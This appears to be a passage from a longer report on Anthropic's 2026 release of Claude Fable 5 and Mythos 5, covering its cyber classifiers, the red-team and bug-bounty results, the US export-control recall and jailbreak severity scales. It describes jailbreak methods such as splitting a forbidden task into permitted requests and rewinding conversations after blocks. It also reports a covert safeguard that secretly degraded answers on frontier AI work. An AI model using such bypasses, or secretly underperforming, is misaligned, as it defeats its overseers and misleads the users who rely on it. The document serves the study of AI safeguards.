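By June 2026 Anthropic thought its filters were good enough to offer the public a model in the same class as Mythos Preview. On 9 June it released one new model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers for cyber, biology and a few other subjects. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but no cyber safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to the Glasswing partners to replace Mythos Preview. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

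The new model was much better at writing exploits than earlier public models. Anthropic (2026) tested it without safeguards on flaws in Firefox 147, as it had tested Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 wrote a complete exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, succeeded in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description. Mythos 5 succeeded in 83.8% of tasks and Opus 4.8 in 78.1%. AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found them about as capable as Mythos Preview. These versions finished the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but no model finished a similar simulation with basic defences such as antivirus software.

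### From request to fallback

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a browser flaw. While the model processes the request, a small detector called a probe reads its activations, the internal numbers it computes from the text. The probe screens all traffic, so it has to use little compute. If it flags the conversation as suspicious, a larger classifier, itself a language model, examines the conversation. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block. The classifiers also check what Fable 5 writes, so they can stop a task that began innocently.

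In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and a notice tells the user which model replied. By default, the API doesn't fall back to another model. It returns a refusal with a coded reason, and programmers can either send the request to another model themselves or switch on automatic fallback. The explicit refusal helps honest developers, whose software might malfunction if the model changed without warning, but it also helps attackers, whose scripts can detect the refusal and try again with different wording.

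### How Anthropic trains the classifiers

Anthropic based the design on Constitutional Classifiers, a method it published in 2025. The developer writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. A language model turns the rules into many harmful and harmless example requests and answers, and rewrites many of them in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks. The developer then trains a classifier on the examples. To change what the filter blocks, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples. The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Its successor put a probe that uses little compute in front of a stronger classifier, as Fable 5 does.

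Anthropic first used such filters against chemical and biological weapons. In its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, it focused particularly on universal jailbreaks. That made sense for biology, because someone building a weapon needs help with many different steps. In cybersecurity, a narrow jailbreak can do more damage, since a single working exploit may be enough to break into a company.

To train Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then had automated attackers try to beat the classifiers, added their attacks to the training data and repeated the process. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because those make large-scale abuse possible. This training probably works better against attacks similar to those in the data than against a method that nobody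 at Anthropic has thought of.

After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains the cyber classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, worms, evading antivirus software, sabotaging a power plant | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, moving through a network, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
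| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an intrusion | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

Prohibited use includes some defensive work, such as testing whether antivirus software can be evaded. Anthropic blocks this work because it helps attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers the ordinary work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems. Only the tester's identity and the client's permission distinguish that work from a crime, and a classifier that reads the conversation can't verify either.

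### The safety margin

Classifiers make most of their mistakes on requests near the line between harmless and harmful, which is why developers add a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A slightly misleading prompt might get Fable 5 to find a simple flaw that any other model could find, a task Anthropic had blocked only as a precaution. The user would have to mislead the classifiers much more to obtain ransomware. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only behaviour within the margin. It is more worried by one that unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and most worried by a universal one.

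This protection is weaker against an attacker who completely hides the subject of a request. A request that looks like ordinary programming falls outside the margin, however wide Anthropic makes it. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had already used this method, giving Claude separate tasks that each looked legitimate.

### What the launch tests found

Anthropic ran some of the launch tests itself and commissioned others. Several of the outside testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5.

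| Who ran the test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with no attempt to evade the classifiers | Fable 5 | No progress on cyber benchmarks |
| Anthropic, using an automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of short cyber tasks completed |
| Gray Swan and Anthropic, public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak and two narrow ones in about 100,000 attempts |
| Gray Swan and Anthropic, private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
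| An outside partner that Anthropic does not name | Fable 5's final safeguards | No compliance with harmful single requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | Answers to single harmful requests, and some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |

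The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 worked on the problem for some time before the classifiers intervened. The result shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised hacking, but a real attacker would try to hide the purpose of the work.

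Anthropic said at launch that its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that evidence comes from the public competition, in which people attacked Opus 4.8, and Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, because Anthropic has to train a probe on each model's own activations. Participants also had no API access, which ruled out heavy automation, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The private competition used Fable 5 but was much smaller.

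Anthropic's automated attacker had some advantages that the human participants lacked. It was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained without refusals, and it could send Fable 5 up to 400 messages, rewind the conversation after a block and break the task into pieces. It completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their ordinary safeguards. Because the earlier models could usually do these tasks, the low figure for Fable 5 reflects its filters and not a lack of skill. However, the tasks were mostly simple, and some involved little more than encrypting files on a remote server.

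The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single requests, but AISI's experts took only a few hours to develop one that did. The results probably differ because the partner used published techniques, which Anthropic could train against, while AISI developed its own. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it warned that the time it took does not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

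Other contractors had similar difficulty with complete attacks. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its Firefox method to the launch safeguards, and the method did not work for other kinds of attack. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. Another firm, ALICE, completed none of its tasks but found that the classifiers treated borderline requests inconsistently.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A well-funded criminal group could spend longer, but it would have to experiment on Anthropic's own system, where each failed attempt gives the company another chance to detect the attack. Anthropic aims to make developing a jailbreak so slow and expensive that it can find and fix the jailbreak before anyone uses it widely.

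### Why a flag leads to a weaker model and not a ban

Anthropic said that its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those sessions were malicious, but an example with assumed numbers shows why Anthropic responds so mildly to flagged sessions. Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and that the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, including 99 of the malicious ones. Then only 99 of the 50,000 flagged sessions, or about 0.2%, would be malicious.

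| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 49,901 | 949,999 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifiers catch 99% of malicious sessions, but only about one flagged session in 500 is malicious because harmless sessions are so much more common. If Anthropic banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about 500 honest users for each attacker. It would also soon ban many regular customers, since a harmless user with an independent 5% chance of a flag in each session would have a 64% chance of at least one flag in 20 sessions.

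Refusing would be less drastic than a ban, but nearly 50,000 honest users would still get no answer. With fallback, they get one from Opus 4.8, which is good enough for many purposes. Fallback lets Anthropic use a wider safety margin because each mistake does less harm to the user. A ban needs stronger evidence than a single flag, such as a pattern across many sessions.

The 99 malicious users also get answers from Opus 4.8. That model wrote some working Firefox exploits, and Anthropic's automated attacker got it to complete more than half of the short tasks, so *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) overstates its limits in cyber by saying it lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests. A better justification for the fallback is that anyone could already use Opus 4.8, so an attacker gains nothing new. The larger danger is the one malicious session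 that the classifiers miss, because that user gets the full capability of Mythos 5.

### The cost to legitimate security work

The average can be under 5% even if the classifiers flag one profession far more often. If security workers accounted for 2% of sessions, the classifiers could flag every one of those sessions and the average could still be below 5%. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic categorizes incident response as benign, so the classifiers had apparently blocked work they were supposed to allow. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

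The classifier that Anthropic retrained during Fable 5's suspension in June temporarily made this worse by flagging harmless coding and debugging more often. When such a block delays a patch, the system stays open to attack for longer, so false positives in this field harm security as well as business.

Anthropic directed security teams to Opus 4.8. Those accepted into its Cyber Verification Program faced fewer restrictions, but they were still using a weaker model than Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, would run on Mythos 5, and that partners would build the model into their own security products. Customers receive a list of flaws or a patch, but can't give Mythos 5 their own instructions.

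Limiting the output in this way lets many more organisations benefit without being vetted as strictly as Glasswing partners. It suits a hospital or a software company that wants its code repaired. It is less useful to a penetration tester, who has to improvise and often needs an exploit to convince a client that a flaw matters. It also carries some risk, because attackers would be interested in a list of flaws in widely used open-source code.

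### Hidden limits on AI development

When Fable 5 launched, one of its safeguards operated without notifying users. If classifiers detected work on frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing specialised chips, the model still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less effective. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable protections.

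Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The policy was in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, and critics found it within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said Anthropic had secretly undermined his access to tools he needed for research. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase its power without stopping the race. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the claim that safety is a pretext for monopoly.

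The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cyber requests already did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so making one robust enough takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, and it had expected this one to cause very few false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

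The explanation is plausible, because attackers can learn from a visible block which attempts fail. But secretly giving worse answers harms honest users more than refusing would. If they know that Fable 5 has blocked a request, they can use another tool, but they may trust a deliberately poor answer and build on it. A scientist measuring the model's research ability would also have recorded a false result. And once customers know that some answers are secretly worse, they have reason to doubt others. Anthropic warned, however, that the visible version would catch more harmless requests.

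### Copying the model and keeping the records

Another group of classifiers screens for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The Alibaba-affiliated operators with the fraudulent accounts were distilling Claude. A successful copy of Fable 5 could have much of its skill without any of its filters, so distillation can defeat gated release even if nobody steals the weights or finds a jailbreak.

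When the classifiers flag a distillation attempt, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the copier can still learn from the answers, but from a weaker model. Distillation is also hard to recognise from one conversation. A student might ask for a mathematics problem to be solved with each step explained, and a company copying the model might send a million requests just like it. Detection therefore depends largely on seeing how requests relate across accounts.

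With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. Some business customers had previously used its models under agreements that it would keep nothing. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect attacks spread over many requests, find new jailbreaks and reduce false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic calls the models under this policy "Covered Models".

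Thirty days of records would let investigators reconstruct much of an operation like the French-speaking hacktivist's month-long campaign. They would be less useful against an attacker who worked slowly over several months. Even a short retention period leaves confidential material from banks, hospitals and law firms on another company's servers, where a thief could steal it or a court could order its disclosure.

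Customers objected, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes. On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this protects privacy as well as keeping no data would and still lets the company police malicious use. According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the system would roll out gradually from the autumn, and eligible customers could use the new Fable 5.1 with no data retention in the meantime.

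Holding the data this way means customers don't have to trust Anthropic with their secrets. But if the customer is the attacker, or an intruder has taken over the customer's systems, the attacker controls records that might incriminate them. The arrangement can work only if the customer cannot delete or change the records without being noticed. During the interim period, Anthropic would have had little to search if it had discovered an attack by an exempt customer a week after it happened.

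### Fable 5.1 and the ageing fallback

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. The main change for security work is that Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws in source code. It is still not allowed to write exploits or search compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. However, attackers can also read open-source code, and a defender that depends on an old program from a defunct supplier may have only the binary.

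ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's claim that the changes cut false positives by 60%, partly because the model is now allowed to search for flaws. The reduction therefore reflects both a better classifier and a more permissive rule. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5, a newer model in the weaker Opus line. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the underlying model is better at cyberattacks.

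Outside testers again failed to get a complete exploit from the public model alone. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into requests that the rules allow, such as fixing a flaw, testing the fix or writing a small general-purpose tool. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, but it doesn't present this as a test result. The exploits all involved publicly documented flaws. Even if Anthropic is right about them, Fable 5.1 might help more when the same method is used on a harder target.

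In June, Anthropic said that blocked requests would fall back to the most recent Opus model, which was then Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was available by September, but Fable 5.1 still sent blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. The results on the Firefox 147 exercise may explain why.

| Model, with safeguards off | Attempts that produced a full exploit |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 70.8% |
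| Mythos 5 | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% |

Opus 5 is much closer to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had refused to release, than to Opus 4.8. Using Opus 5 as the fallback would send blocked users to a model that itself needs strong cyber filters. Those filters would have to block some of the same requests, so users might then need a second fallback.

Anthropic can avoid this by keeping Opus 4.8, but each false positive will then hurt honest users more as the gap between the two models grows. In June, being sent from Fable 5 to the next best model was a modest loss, but a year later being sent to the same model might be little better than a refusal. Keeping the old model also does less to contain attackers once a stronger one is on sale, because a user whom Fable 5.1 sends to Opus 4.8 can put the question directly to Opus 5, where the classifiers trigger less often.

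Verification can partly solve this problem, because users who prove they do defensive work don't need the fallback. Anthropic planned in September to add Mythos 5.1 to its Cyber Verification Program, which Glasswing members began to join in October. Verification will help organised security teams more than students, volunteers and small firms, who may have trouble proving what they do.

Anthropic can also allow more as other models improve, because its definition of the most sensitive kind of flaw-finding depends on what other widely available models can do. The new rule on source code fits this pattern. In a test on open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so blocking Fable 5.1 from searching source code for flaws would have withheld almost nothing. Anthropic could allow exploit-writing too if Opus 5's successors close the remaining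 gap. Each change would add little to what attackers could already do, but the public would eventually have the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

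## The recall of Fable 5 over a jailbreak

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline three days after releasing it to the public. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic agreed that the method worked but denied that it made the model dangerous. Neither side could cite an accepted measure of how serious a jailbreak is.

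### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, tested the model that week. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite the safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

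Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with Amazon, that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. In their account, the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did so the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber skills of all the leading models, including those from other developers. Axios's sources describe a more deliberate approach. They say Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

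Accounts of Friday 12 June also differ. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Politico. The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

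### Why an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

The directive required Anthropic to get the government's approval before giving access to the models to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. It did not order the company to shut the models down. American export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The requirement therefore covered a French engineer in California as well as one in Paris, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

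The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign accounts would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that many companies had built Claude into internal tools and automated agents, which might pass on requests from foreign staff or contractors. Anthropic could not see who was behind those requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned in his letter of criminal and civil penalties for breaking the order, so the company switched off both models for all customers. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

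Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers not designed for AI systems open to the public, especially those used only through an API. He also saw a possible conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

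### The dispute over what Amazon had found

The government never explained its technical reasoning in public, and its letter gave Anthropic no details. Unnamed officials told Axios that the jailbreak gave access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. They did not see other companies' models as comparable threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated.

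At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the matter. He said the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

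Most of the technical account therefore comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the flaws as few, minor and already known. The company said other public models could find them without any bypass, and that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model.

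On 30 June Anthropic added that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic lists had reproduced the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. In her view, the researchers had obtained the kind of help that every AI model needs to give defenders.

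Anthropic placed the behaviour within the safety margin. That is easy to accept for finding simple flaws, which the company classes as low-risk, but harder for the exploit demonstration. Even if the demonstration was trivial, Anthropic classes exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass. An earlier dispute over which organisations could use Mythos is a better explanation. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls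 before Fable 5 came out.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which press reports named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. Relations between Anthropic and the government were also poor because of a dispute over military use, in which the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Amazon report may have prompted the controls without being the only reason for them.

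### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended two days later without an agreement. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build these, and Anthropic had said at launch that a fully jailbreak-proof model was probably impossible.

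On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 at first remained limited to the American group. Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, came back before Fable 5, which has them, because the government was willing to rely on knowing who the users were.

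Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. By then OpenAI had also limited the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had tools to restrict their models if they ignored the voluntary process in the president's executive order of 2 June.

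### What the new classifier fixed

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also mistakenly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

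The 99% figure applies to one known technique, not to new methods or heavily altered versions of the old one. A user could also get past a safeguard that rarely fails by trying repeatedly. If one attempt in 100 succeeded and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless Anthropic noticed the failed attempts first.

If Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier did little for security, because the technique it blocked gave attackers nothing new. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The classifier also interrupted honest programmers more often. It makes more sense as a condition for ending the dispute, or as a precaution in case the technique could do more than the report had shown.

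Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, so its approval is some evidence that the safeguards worked well. But the wording is Anthropic's, and the company gave no test results or description of what CAISI had tried. Both sides also had reason by then to present the outcome as a success.

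If CAISI did think highly of the original safeguards, that is a problem for the government's case, because Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses models for the department. CAISI may have reached its view only after the order, or officials may have worried less about the filters than about the model's skill and its foreign users, but Kessler's testimony doesn't settle the question.

In July, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that none of the attacks on Fable 5 met that standard. This supports the claim that the redeployed model resists broad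 attacks built from known methods. It is much weaker evidence that the model resists unpublished methods or narrow bypasses like Amazon's, which would not have counted as universal.

### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic responded to the episode by proposing a common severity scale, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four criteria:

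- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

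In the fuller draft that Anthropic published in early July, an assessor scores each criterion and adds the scores to reach one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower, for example if the jailbreak has already produced a critical new flaw in widely used software.

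Later in the year the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar scheme called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the framework scores each criterion from zero to three and groups the criteria into severity (the first two) and likelihood (the other two). Capability gain again limits the final rating. The forum says a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary security practice and platform rules should deal with it. The forum called version 1.0 a work in progress, took comments until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then.

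The table below uses the forum's definitions. The last two columns apply them to the Amazon finding and to a hypothetical prompt that is posted online and makes Fable 5 carry out almost any cyberattack task. The ratings in these columns are not official.

| Criterion | Scores 0 if | Scores 3 if | Amazon finding | Public universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do as well | The model performs about as it would without safeguards | 0 on Anthropic's evidence, higher if the government was right | 3 |
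| Breadth | It works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | Low, since it found several flaws but produced one exploit | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice gets an automated attack with little effort | Uncertain, though Anthropic reportedly called the bypass relatively simple | 3 if pasting in the prompt is enough |
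| Discoverability | Finding it takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | Above 0, since Amazon found it within two days of the launch | 3 |

The universal jailbreak would be critical. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic gives its top rating, CJS-4, to a very similar example, a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. If a red team found the same prompt and told only Anthropic, the prompt would score zero for discoverability, because Anthropic's draft gives that score to techniques that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The severity could then change overnight if the prompt leaked.

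The Amazon finding's severity rating depends on the first row, capability gain. If Anthropic is right, the gain is zero and the other three scores don't matter. If officials were right that the bypass gave access to skills particular to Mythos, the finding would get a real severity rating. The scale alone would not have ended the June dispute, but it would have narrowed it to a question testers can answer, namely how much better an attacker does with the jailbroken model than with the alternatives.

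### Is "other models can do it too" a sound defence?

The defence follows from the idea of uplift. A safeguard that blocks what any free tool can do delays attackers by a few minutes and deprives defenders of a useful service. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, recalling Fable 5 does not protect the target. During the suspension, Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a Claude model less powerful than Fable 5 to infect a test machine with ransomware.

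But Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon demonstrated, while the danger depends on everything the technique could unlock. Those flaws were so easy that the comparison could not distinguish Fable 5 from a much weaker model. A jailbreak that produces only easy results still shows that the safeguards can be bypassed. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level skills, and it may have checked this on harder tasks, but it has not published such a check.

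A better test would use the Amazon technique on Fable 5 in the Firefox 147 exercise. A success rate near Opus 4.8's 9% would strongly support Anthropic's defence, while one near Mythos 5's 88% would show that the technique had unlocked almost all of the extra skill that Mythos 5 has over Opus 4.8. Testers should also record the cost and the number of attempts, because a model that finds the same flaw ten times as fast still helps an attacker who has thousands of programs to search.

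Every developer can use the defence, so the least protected capable model sets the standard for all of them. In FAR.AI's test, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the testers spent more than $14,200 on Fable 5 without finding one. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try one of the other two. For any task those models can do, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little, and both severity scales would give it a low score. A low score can therefore mean either that the jailbreak is harmless or that the same harm is already easy to cause with another model.

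Anthropic's draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This lower rating is reassuring because defenders have had years to install the patch. It would be much less reassuring if the rating had fallen because several weakly protected models had learned to write new exploits. One more jailbreak would then add almost nothing to what attackers could do, but they would already be better equipped than before. Jassy's reported worry about all the leading models fits that situation better than a recall of one of them does.

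## Outside red teams against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's recall was narrow. In the same spring and summer, the UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released both models to the public.

### GPT-5.5 beside Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. In its list of publications, the UK AI Security Institute describes GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it has tested on cyber tasks and the second, after Mythos Preview, to finish one of its simulated network attacks.

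OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in the institute's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of expert-level exercises, each testing a narrow skill, when it had five attempts at each. This was the highest score of any model so far, up from 71.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The margins of error were large (about 13 points for GPT-5.5), so AISI could not say with confidence that GPT-5.5 was ahead of its closest rivals.

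Published results for GPT-5.5 on the 32-step attack on a corporate network differ. OpenAI's April card reported that it finished in 1 of 10 attempts, when the record was 3 of 10. AISI's article in May gave 3 of 10, and OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 gave 2 of 10. AISI may have tested different versions or allowed more computing, since it found that scores kept rising with more computing up to its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The differences could also be due to chance. All three results are compatible with the summary in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that GPT-5.5 is about as good at this task as the first version of Mythos Preview.

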